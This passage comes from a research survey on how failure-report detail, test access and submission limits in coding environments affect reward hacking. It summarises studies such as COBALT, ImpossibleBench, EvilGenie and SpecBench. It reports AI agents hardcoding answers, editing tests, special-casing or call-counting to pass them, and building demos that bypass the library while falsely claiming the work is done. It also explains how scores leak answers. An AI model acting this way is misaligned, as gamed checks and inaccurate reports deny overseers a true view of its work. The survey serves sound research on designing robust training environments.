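After training, a policy may receive failure reports that look different from those it trained on, such as a compiler message, a long log or a user's complaint that the program doesn't work. Some of these changes seem to do little harm. Gehring and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reports had a different format and also listed the tests that passed. With feedback, the 8B model scored 5.6 points higher than its untrained version on HumanEval+ and 2.6 points higher on MBPP+. Without feedback, it gained 2.2 points on HumanEval+ and lost 1.3 on MBPP+. This suggests that the model could still use the reports in their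 new format. The evidence is weaker for the 70B model, which gained 5.4 points on HumanEval+ with or without feedback.

Showing the trained models more failures than they saw in training had mixed effects. When Gehring and colleagues showed them up to eight failed tests, including private ones, the 70B model improved by about 3 points. The 8B model improved by 0.9 points on the validation problems but lost 1.6 on the test problems. These figures are hard to interpret because the private tests also determined the score.

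*MURPHY* also tested a trained Qwen model in two other repair procedures, where it still outscored the comparison method, by 5.5 and 2.7 points. COBALT's models were trained on episodes of at most three programs but continued to improve slightly after the third. Self-distillation has the largest difference between training and testing, since its models learn from failure reports in training and then solve the test problems without seeing one.

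None of these experiments switched a policy from detailed reports to bare verdicts, or the reverse. A policy that always reads "expected 28, got 29" in training gets little practice at finding the failing input itself. If it is later told only that one test failed, it may be unable to proceed. A policy trained on verdicts alone gets no practice at reading tracebacks. Single-attempt training, which involves no reports, raised the 70B Llama model's score with feedback from 27.5% to 32.9%, but Gehring and colleagues' full method reached 40.1%. The 8B model gained almost nothing from single-attempt training. Some skill at using reports can therefore come from general coding ability, at least in a larger model, but direct practice adds more.

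An environment could vary the amount of detail between episodes, so that the policy practises with every level. No experiment cited here tests this. A more modest option is to train the model on both first attempts and attempts after test feedback, and to score the two separately. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) does this for GLM-4.7-Flash on C++ tasks.

An environment can also match deployment without revealing the graders' answers. Developers' tools print compiler errors and tracebacks all the time, and a project's existing tests print expected values. A policy can learn to read these messages from visible tests while the tests that determine its reward stay hidden.

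## How revealed answers end up hardcoded

When a failure report contains the expected answer, a model can fit its program to that answer in several ways, some of which look much like real fixes. How often models do this seems to depend heavily on whether a correct program could have passed the test.

### From a printed answer to a program that fits it

In the leap-year example, the hardcoded branch checks for the printed input and returns the expected value. If the report gives the expected value without the input, the model lacks the information it needs to write that check. Training can favour such a branch, and so can an automated search that keeps the best-scoring version of a program without changing the model's weights.

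Chen and colleagues, who developed COBALT, distinguish three forms of test-fitting: hardcoding, logic overfitting and *semantic drifting*, in which the program ends up solving a different task. Each can make February 1900 come out as 28:

```python
# Hardcoding: one input gets its own answer
if year == 1900 and month == 2:
    return 28

# Logic overfitting: a general rule, bent to fit 1900
if month == 2:
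    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0 else 28

# Semantic drifting: month lengths in an ordinary year
if month == 2:
    return 28
```

The bent rule removes the leap day from every century year, including 2000. The drifted program ignores leap years, so it passes only if none of the other eleven visible tests covers February in a leap year.

| Program | Wrong Februaries from 2000 to 2399 |
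|---|---|
| Original program | 3 |
| With the hardcoded branch | 3 |
| With the bent rule | 1 |
| With the drifted task | 97 |
| With the full Gregorian rule | 0 |

The hardcoded branch makes one more visible test pass but does not correct February in any year of those four centuries. Almost any hidden test on a leap year would expose the drifted program, but the other two are harder to catch.

Drift can be hard to tell from a real repair. The original program follows the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, so the correct fix also changes which calendar the program implements. The only way to tell which change is right is to check the task description.

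### What models do with a wrong expected answer

Chen and colleagues tested whether models would give up correct programs to satisfy wrong tests. They started with 250 programming contest problems, each with four visible tests, and dropped those whose visible tests all had the same output, which left 184. In each remaining problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests. In the leap-year example, the tests might then expect 29 days for February 1900 and 28 for February 2024, so a correct program would fail both.

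After each attempt, the model saw one failing visible test, either correct or swapped. It could revise its program up to eight times, and every version was scored on correct hidden tests. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests.

| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
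| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| R1-Distill 8B after training | 40.3 | 37.9 | 35.3 |

All six models finished below their starting scores. GPT-5's score moved up and down because the model fitted its code to whichever test it had just seen, then undid the change when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score kept falling, although it rose over successive revisions when all the tests were correct.

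The researchers then counted the revisions in which a model saw a swapped test and changed its program to pass it, while also passing every correct visible test. GPT-5 sorted these revisions into the three forms and agreed with the researchers' labels on 47 of 50 examples. In one example of hardcoding, the task was to recognise prime numbers and a swapped test treated 0 as prime, so the model added a branch that returned `True` for 0. In an example of drift, the task was to find the least a shopper must pay if he can steal items while the cashier is busy. The model let the shopper skip the checkout, so its program printed 0 for every input.

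Drift was the most common form for most of the models, at 40–70% of the cases, and hardcoding was relatively rare. Qwen3 8B after training was an exception:

| Qwen3 8B | Hardcoding | Logic overfitting | Semantic drifting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73 | 67 | 89 | 229 |
| After training | 435 | 171 | 249 | 855 |
| After training that included wrong tests | 15 | 6 | 64 | 85 |

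With 16 runs per problem and eight revisions per run, each version of the model made about 23,500 revisions, so 855 cases are about 3.6% of that total. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because a revision counted as a case only if it passed all the correct visible tests. But the number of cases nearly quadrupled, while the model's first-attempt score rose by about a fifth.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to trust execution feedback because the feedback in training was always correct. The trained model had gone through ordinary single-attempt training before COBALT, so the comparison doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

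Adding 6,894 examples with swapped outputs to the training data reduced the cases to 85. The model's score on the swapped problems then rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions. The added caution lowered its final score on ordinary LiveCodeBench problems only slightly, to 37.4% from 38.0% without the wrong tests in training. The change helped R1-Distill 8B less. Its total rose from 61 before training to 196 after training without wrong tests, and was still 119 when wrong tests were included. Its hardcoding cases numbered 9, 40 and 23 in the same three conditions.

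### Why a wrong test differs from a right one

Following a wrong test and overfitting a correct one are different problems. If a failure report wrongly lists 29 as the expected number of days in February 1900, the model should keep its correct program and accept the failure. If the report correctly lists 28, the model should change its program, and the expected value is useful evidence about how. A model that learns to doubt reports could still hardcode the expected value when it is correct.

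Only an incorrect program can pass a swapped test, but with a correct test, the Gregorian rule and the hardcoded branch both pass, and the model may well choose the rule. The 855 cases therefore don't show how often the model would hardcode a correct answer.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) roughly compare the two situations in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and a script that, after a failure, printed the input, the program's output and the expected output. The agents could also open the file with the visible tests. Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the task description. The benchmark ImpossibleBench creates such conflicts on purpose by altering tests.

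| Agent | Hardcoded, 145 clear problems | Hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |

Nine problems are too few to give a precise rate, but the contrast is large. These agents had full access to the correct answers and rarely hardcoded them, even though they failed many of the clear problems. However, the models date from 2025, and the experiment did not reward them for passing the visible tests, whereas training might.

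Claude Code wrote heuristic solutions more often than it hardcoded answers. Gabor and colleagues use the term for programs that work on many inputs but do not solve the problem in general, such as one that searches exhaustively on small inputs and returns 0 for every large one. Claude Code wrote such programs for 30 of the 145 clear problems. Three of them passed all the visible and hidden tests, and a search for copied constants would not have caught them either.

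Some programs are hard to classify. One calculated each answer, then compared it with a list of known results that contained the tests' answers, but only to print it with the expected number of decimal places.

### Correct answers in a failure report

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found that a coding agent often hardcoded correct answers on a real software task. They wanted a program that reads an automatic transcript of someone reciting the Quran, identifies the verses and divides the text by verse. The agent worked unsupervised for up to an hour or 30 experiments. In each experiment, it changed the program, ran the scorer and kept the change if the score improved. The score was the sum of three kinds of error, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

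In the first study, the scorer used the same 258 recordings throughout, and its failure report printed the expected verse numbers. Three runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and three of Codex with GPT-5.5 all arrived at the same general algorithm. The three final Codex programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while the Claude programs contained none. One Codex program mapped a single garbled transcript directly to its verse.

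Each verse has a six-digit number, so the researchers counted the distinct six-digit strings in a program. Some of these could be legitimate constants, such as the number of a chapter's first verse, which makes the count an upper limit on memorised answers.

Codex finished with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude, but much of that lead came late. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, at which point Codex's scores were between 0.026 and 0.044. Codex then continued and added special cases for many of the remaining failures. The instructions did not forbid this, and every special case that lowered the score met the rule for keeping a change.

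For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes together:

- They set aside 107 recordings as a held-out set, leaving 151 for the agents to work with.
- They removed the expected verse numbers from the failure report.
- They told both agents about the held-out set and that memorised answers would not carry over to it.
- They gave each run a fresh workspace, with no access to earlier runs.

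None of the six new programs contained a hardcoded verse number. Codex still got its error on the training recordings below 0.01 in two of its three runs, but it did so with code that looked general.

The shorter failure report may have contributed, but so may each of the other changes. The warning gave the agents a reason not to memorise, whatever the report contained. The smaller training set left fewer recordings to memorise. Separate workspaces may have mattered too, because the runs in the first study shared a version history, so a later Codex run could have copied special cases from an earlier one. The researchers found no sign of this, but they couldn't rule it out.

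Removing the verse numbers from the report may not have hidden them from the agents. The agents ran the scorer in their own workspaces, so the answers for the training recordings were probably still on disk. To measure the report's effect, the researchers would need to repeat the first study and remove only the expected verse numbers from the report. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 versions of the experiment. The researchers propose a follow-up that varies only the warning.

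Telling a model not to use the tests may do little by itself. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) compared prompts with and without the test cases and counted how many of 854 tests the models passed only when they could see them. The models gained 213 to 230 tests with no restriction and 211 to 227 when the prompt told them not to use the tests. That prompt only prohibited using the tests, though, while Askarbekuly and colleagues explained why memorising would be useless. Models can also use visible tests legitimately, to work out what an unclear description means.

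The second study also shows that the agents did not need the printed answers. On the held-out recordings, the combined error in identifying and splitting verses averaged 0.085 for Codex and 0.121 for Claude. Codex did worse on the full score because one of its programs mistook ordinary speech for recitation, which alone added 0.5. The researchers had expected Codex's programs to transfer poorly. But they had no unused recordings to score the first study's programs on, so it is unknown whether memorisation had made those programs better or worse on new recitations.

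### Failing hidden tests without copying answers

The *held-out gap* is the difference between a program's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Hardcoding produces a large gap, but so can ordinary incomplete work.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers large programming tasks, such as writing a compiler or a database. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features. On the compiler task, Codex produced a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned its stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected the table for its higher visible score.

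Shorter failure reports would not have prevented this, because Codex got the outputs by running the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler. A model can produce the expected answer itself if it can read a test's input and has access to software that already solves the task.

A database from the same study contained no stored answers, but it passed all the visible tests and only 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each type of query separately, so a query that joined two tables and then grouped the results failed. Zhao and colleagues found that failures of this kind were far more common than deliberate exploits.

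Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points when the researchers made more tests visible. Revealing more about the tests can therefore show a model what it has missed, but can also give it more individual cases to patch.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents could build other AI agents from written requirements. In each of the ten tasks that started from scratch, the coding agent could try its work on two visible cases and received a score and a summary of the problems. Six held-out cases then determined the result. Eleven of the 50 runs finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged only 9.9 on the held-out ones.

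Wang and colleagues describe one of those eleven agents as hardcoding its two visible cases. Other causes must explain much of the gap. Of the traced runs on held-out cases, 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. The held-out cases also covered requirements that the visible ones left out. Any group of agents chosen for high scores on two cases will also tend to do worse on others, even if none of them fitted its work to the tests.

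The evidence of fitting was clearer when the task was to improve an existing agent. On an office-task benchmark called PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built an agent that used keywords to match each task to instructions written for the visible categories. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones. This could happen without any individual answer appearing in the code, so it is closer to logic overfitting than to hardcoding.

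Removing all the visible cases made the results worse. For an agent that translates scientific PDFs, the average held-out score was 0 with no visible cases, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. For an agent that turns documents into slides, the scores were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. Each average comes from only three runs with widely varying scores, so the drop from two cases to four may be due to chance.

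In *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents also did much better with tools and feedback but still failed on some new inputs. The benchmark has 136 tasks in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from a set of rules. In up to four turns, a coding agent could run its program on one example dataset and receive either a compiler error or a sample of the facts that differed from the expected output. Its program was scored on other datasets. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 53.2% for the same model answering once without tools or feedback. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 solved 86.8%, compared with 64.2%.

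Much of the improvement came from fewer compile failures. For Codex, the average number fell from 35.0 to 0.3, while the number of programs that compiled but gave wrong results fell only from 28.7 to 22.7. For Claude Code, compile failures fell from 19.7 to 0.3 and wrong results from 29.0 to 17.0. A compiler error contains no expected answer, so an environment could provide much of this help without revealing its tests. The agents also had file and shell tools, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the tools from that of the feedback.

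Among programs that matched the example dataset exactly, 13% of Codex's and 11% of Claude Code's failed on the held-out datasets. Li and colleagues treat these failures as signs of overfitting, but a program can be right on one dataset and wrong on another even if the model saw neither. Determining how many of these failures the feedback caused would require the corresponding failure rate for programs written without feedback.

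### Experiments that change only the feedback

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of detail. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) tested agents on writing control software for simulated devices under four conditions. In two conditions, the agent had a single submission and no feedback from the graders' tests. In the other two, it could resubmit for up to an hour, with only a verdict as feedback in one and a detailed report in the other.

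Only the last two conditions allow a fair comparison of levels of detail, because the others also changed the number of submissions. But, as in Menet and colleagues' experiment, the same tests supplied the feedback and decided success, so code fitted to those tests would still have counted as a success. With 15 runs per model and condition, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly 44 to 49 percentage points.

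*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used separate tests for feedback and grading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o tried to fix bugs in existing Python projects, and each model also wrote a test for each bug from the bug report. If its first patch failed this test, the model had up to 15 rounds to revise it. The researchers varied whether the model saw the test itself and whether it saw diagnostic details such as the suspected faulty line. With neither, it was told only whether the patch had passed. The researchers then ran the project's real tests to check whether the bug was fixed.

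| Model | Feedback | Revised patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and details | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Details only | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verdict only | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| GPT-4o | Test and details | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| GPT-4o | Details only | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 16 | 11 (69%) |

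Less detail led to fewer patches that passed the generated test, including fewer that fixed the bug. The share that failed the real tests stayed high, with no clear trend. With only 14 to 22 patches in each row, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect.

Much of this overfitting probably did not come from copied answers. In one case, a web framework displayed JSON data in the wrong format. The revised patch converted the data correctly for the generated test, but for a value that JSON can't represent, it showed an empty placeholder instead of the text the real test expected. Hiding the expected answer would not have helped the model find this edge case. Some of the generated tests may also have been wrong, and in a few cases the model changed the test instead of the code.

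Ahmed and colleagues' result broadly agrees with İşcan's finding that fixed small models did not fit visible tests more often when they could see the expected outputs. Neither study rewarded a model over many episodes for passing the tests it saw, which would be necessary to test Chen and colleagues' warning about training. These experiments therefore do not measure how feedback detail affects hardcoding during training.

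## Hiding the tests, locking them, and allowing more submissions

A report containing only the word "Failed" omits the expected answer, but the policy may still be able to open `test_calendar.py` and read the 28 there. If it can also edit the file, it can change the 28 to 29 instead of fixing its program. Access to the test files is therefore a separate setting from the wording of the failure report, and so is the number of submissions.

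### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) varied both settings on tasks that have no honest solution. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified to contradict the task description. A *one-off* change replaces one expected value, so a test might demand 29 days for February 2023. A *conflicting* change keeps the original assertion and adds a second one, so the same call must return both 28 and 29. A program can pass only by violating the description, so the pass rate serves as a cheating rate. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that the original fix or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks. The 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems did not go through this check.

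On SWE-bench, the agents could read and edit the tests and received feedback after each failed submission. The prompt told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones.

Agents cheated in four ways. They edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, built objects that compare equal to anything, or counted the calls to a function so that the same input could give two different results. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs.

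### Full, read-only and hidden access

With read-only access, the agent can study the tests, but the scorer restores the original tests before grading. Honest performance stayed close to what it was with full access. Cheating fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that had relied on editing the tests. The other three cheating methods still worked because they change only the program.

Another experiment by Zhong and colleagues suggests that models can still cheat often when they cannot edit anything. On LiveCodeBench, the models saw the tests in the prompt and had no tools. GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the conflicting problems under two looser prompts. One asked it to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, and the other also asked it to pass all the tests. The rate fell to 1% when the prompt told it to stop if a test was flawed and not to write code to fit that test.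 For o3, the same change lowered the rate from more than 85% to 33%. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero. This follows almost directly from the design, since an agent that has never seen an altered value can match it only by luck or by accepting several kinds of answer. The result shows that hiding the tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but not whether the model would cheat if it had the opportunity.

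Hiding the tests also lowered the pass rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks. Some of the lost passes were probably honest solutions, because tests settle details that a bug report leaves open. But some passes with open tests came from cheating. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to look for cheating in successful attempts at the unaltered tasks, then read some of the attempts it flagged. Most of those they read were real cheats, including edited tests and code that special-cased the tests. The drop in the pass rate therefore overstates how many honest solutions were lost.

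An environment can also show some tests, such as regression tests, and hide others. Regression tests cover behaviour that already works, so showing them reveals little about what a new request should produce. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents requests from the histories of 140 Python projects and graded the results with hidden tests. All but one of the models failed most often by breaking something the request had not touched. Showing agents the regression tests might prevent some of these failures.

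Hidden tests also need technical protection. In *CoHARL* (2026), a component called the proposer rewrites the software that runs the agent, so it could insert the hidden tests into the agent's prompt. In one search with the policy's weights fixed, an automatic check rejected all six of the proposer's changes for trying to restore access to the tests. In the main training run, the researchers found no such access in the five versions they accepted, though they note that inspecting the code cannot rule out access through other channels.

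### More tries, or permission to stop

Zhong and colleagues also compared allowing one submission with allowing several. On average across their models, allowing several raised the pass rate on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

The two changes apply to different tasks, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other. About 6% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Gabor and colleagues' experiment had ambiguous or contradictory tests. If an environment had that share of impossible tasks, the extra submissions would add about 2.8 honest passes and 0.3 cheats per 100 tasks. This assumes every extra pass on a sound task is honest, which the flagged attempts make doubtful.

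The extra submissions also came with feedback, so the comparison does not show whether the submissions or the feedback mattered. Cuadron and Gupta come closer to separating the two. After a failed request, they told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that verification had failed, and repeated the message after each failed repair. The models fixed about 30% of the failures in the first round and 54% to 59% within eight rounds. No round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. Telling the models once which tests had failed worked about as well as three rounds of the message without that detail. A designer who adds a little detail to the feedback can therefore allow fewer submissions.

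More repairs also mean more chances to break working code. In Cuadron and Gupta's main benchmark, each agent works through a chain of 20 requests on its own code. Rejecting the agent's work once after each failed request and allowing one repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, but the share in which a previously passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

An environment can also let an agent stop when it faces a contradictory test. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention`, which ended the attempt at once. With this option, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. The option slightly lowered performance on the unaltered tasks.

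These models had fixed weights. In training, an unrewarded flag would earn no more than an honest failure, while a successful cheat would earn the full reward. Rewarding every flag could teach the policy to flag any hard task. An environment could include some deliberately contradictory tasks and reward flags only on those, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this.

### A passing demo and a dead library

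Even valid tests that reveal no expected answers can distort an agent's work. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a working data table as a reusable library, moving it from the web framework React to another framework, Angular. The agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The grading suite had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser, and the original table passed all of them.

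In one condition, the agents had no access to these tests. In the other two, they could run the suite while they worked, but saw only each test's name and whether it had passed. The prompt for one of these two conditions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and the prompt for the other left that warning out. Each model made three attempts per condition.

Browser tests need a page to interact with, so the suite ran against a small demo application that was supposed to use the library. The researchers checked whether the demo used the library for the table's selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

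| Condition and model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Parts where the demo bypassed the library, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No tests, GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with warning, Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Tests with warning, GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Tests without warning, Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Tests without warning, GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

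Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They checked their work with their own unit tests, which did not cover clicking and dragging. When agents were given the tests, all eleven attempts in which they ran them scored at least 221, but in seven of these the agent had put some of the behaviour directly into the demo. In the GPT attempt that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them.

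In some attempts the library contained working code that the demo never called. The researchers confirmed this by replacing library functions with ones that did nothing. In one GPT attempt, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the change. In a Claude attempt whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed. Another GPT attempt had no library, only a single 1,758-line file, although the agent reported that it had implemented the reusable parts.

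Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were genuine and the agents never saw the test code. But the task description asked for reusable parts and ruled out a single large demo, so the agents disregarded an instruction. The test suite also made this possible, because it checked a demo that the agent wrote. To score the attempts made without tests, the researchers wrote their own demo for each library. A training environment could also supply its own demo, so that only behaviour in the library earned a reward. It would have to specify the library's interface in advance, because each agent had designed its own.

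The experiment included only 18 attempts at one task, so it can't establish how common the problem is. But it shows that withholding expected answers is not enough when the tests cover only some of the task's requirements.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025, and some newer models rarely cheat in current tests. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

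These figures measure something different from ImpossibleBench's. The scenarios are ordinary tasks, and cheating includes crossing other boundaries as well as tampering with the scorer. In one example from Faisal, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. Treating the results as a fall from 54% to 0.8% would therefore compare two different behaviours as well as two models.

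The choice of scenarios also affects the ranking. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's benchmark, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), gives average rates of roughly 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark. In cyber-security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6-Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

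### Do contradictory tests exaggerate the danger?

Most training tasks have an honest solution, so cheating rates from tasks without one may be a poor guide to the effects of ordinary feedback. Gabor and colleagues' results support this objection, because their agents hardcoded answers far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the rates at which 13 models took shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, ranged from 0% to 13.9%. A model may also reasonably suspect that the description is out of date and the test is right. Claude Opus 4.1 defended one of its cheats in ImpossibleBench as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

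However, they also found edited tests and special cases on the unaltered benchmarks, so the behaviour also occurs without contradictory tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing a teammate's work. Artificial tests can also understate cheating. In one environment designed to tempt models, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark. The post describes these results as tentative.

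ImpossibleBench is therefore more useful for comparing settings, such as read-only and hidden tests, than for predicting how often a model will cheat in ordinary work. In training, though, even rare cheating on faulty tests can matter. Suppose a policy cheats successfully in 1% of its attempts at a contradictory task, and GRPO samples eight programs at a time. About 8% of the groups will contain at least one cheat. A lone cheat gets a credit of +0.875, while each of the other seven programs gets −0.125, even if it was an honest attempt. Groups without a cheat produce no update, so everything the policy learns from this task favours cheating.

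A faulty test may do less immediate harm if its failure report gives no details. Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, telling GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only that verification had failed. The work still passed after about 98% of the needless repairs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, wrong expected outputs gave models a false answer to aim for and lowered their scores. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

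## How scores and verdicts leak answers over many submissions

Even a bare verdict or a count of passed tests rules out some possible answers to the tests, and a policy that submits many times can combine these results to learn the right ones. It learns them faster when each result can carry more information.

### Bits per submission

The limits on how much a reply can reveal about the fault also apply to how much it can reveal about the expected answers. For $N$ tests, an overall verdict carries at most 1 bit, a count at most $\log_2(N+1)$ bits, and a separate verdict for every test at most $N$ bits.

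Suppose an environment has 20 tests, each expecting "yes" or "no", and a submission can set each of the 20 answers independently.

| What the environment reports | Most bits per submission | Submissions needed to learn all 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 1 | Up to $2^{20}$, about a million |
| Count of passed tests | 4.4 | About 20 |
| Verdict for each test | 20 | 1 |
| Expected outputs | The complete answers | 1 |

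With a verdict for each test, the policy answers "yes" everywhere. Every test that passes expects "yes", and every other test expects "no".

When the environment reports how many tests passed, the policy also starts with "yes" everywhere, then changes one answer at a time. If the count rises, the right answer to that test is "no", and if it falls, the right answer is "yes". After 19 changes, the policy can work out the last answer from the first count, so it needs 20 submissions in all. Changing two answers at once is faster. The count moves by two if both right answers are the same. If it doesn't change, they differ, and one more submission shows which is which. For random answers, this takes 15 submissions on average. No method can guarantee success with fewer than five, because four counts have only $21^4 = 194{,}481$ possible combinations, and there are about a million possible answer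 lists. In general, the best methods need on the order of $n/\log n$ submissions for $n$ yes-or-no answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) relates this result, which comes from Erdős and Rényi, to test scores.

With only an overall verdict, the policy has to guess the whole list, and each failure rules out only one list in a million. This protection disappears as the policy gets better at the task. If it already knows 18 of the answers, only four lists remain, so it will pass within four submissions.

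Tests with more possible answers leak more slowly unless the environment prints the answers. The correct answer to a test of `days_in_month` can be 28, 29, 30 or 31, so even with a verdict for each test, the policy needs up to three submissions to find it. Feldman and colleagues proved that, when the policy receives only its overall score, the number of submissions needed to inflate that score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. Their best attack on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories, gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 submissions. However, the attack worked best when an existing model had narrowed each image to its two most likely categories. A policy that has already narrowed the answer for February to 28 or 29 is in the same position.

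### Why programs leak more slowly

The 20-answer example fits a machine-learning competition, where an entrant submits a list of answers to known questions. But a program has to compute its answer from its input. The policy might learn that test 7 expects 28 without knowing that its input is February 1900. It then can't write a branch for that test, so the submission counts above are a best case for a policy that writes programs.

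A program can still treat inputs differently when the policy that wrote it has never seen them. It can branch on whether the year is even, or on a hash, a number computed from the input that usually differs between inputs. The policy would then need extra submissions to find out which branch each test takes. A program can also count its own calls, as some programs did in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, and give its seventh answer to the seventh test. An environment can prevent such counting by running each test in a fresh process and changing the test order.

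### Climbing a leaderboard by chance

A policy can also raise its score without working out any single answer for certain. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes such an attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants see a score on one part of the test data during the competition, and a separate part is used for the final ranking.

For yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and builds a final list from the kept lists' majority answer to each question. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on the scored questions, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With $k$ submissions and $n$ scored questions, the final list beats chance by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. By a normal approximation, 400 submissions raise the score on 4,000 questions from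 50% to about 57%. The final list is still right half the time on other questions.

Rounding the score helps only if the rounding is coarse. The attack still works when the reported scores are off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions and 22 points for 20 tests. Rounding the pass rate on 20 tests to the nearest 10% changes it by at most 5 points, which is well within that limit.

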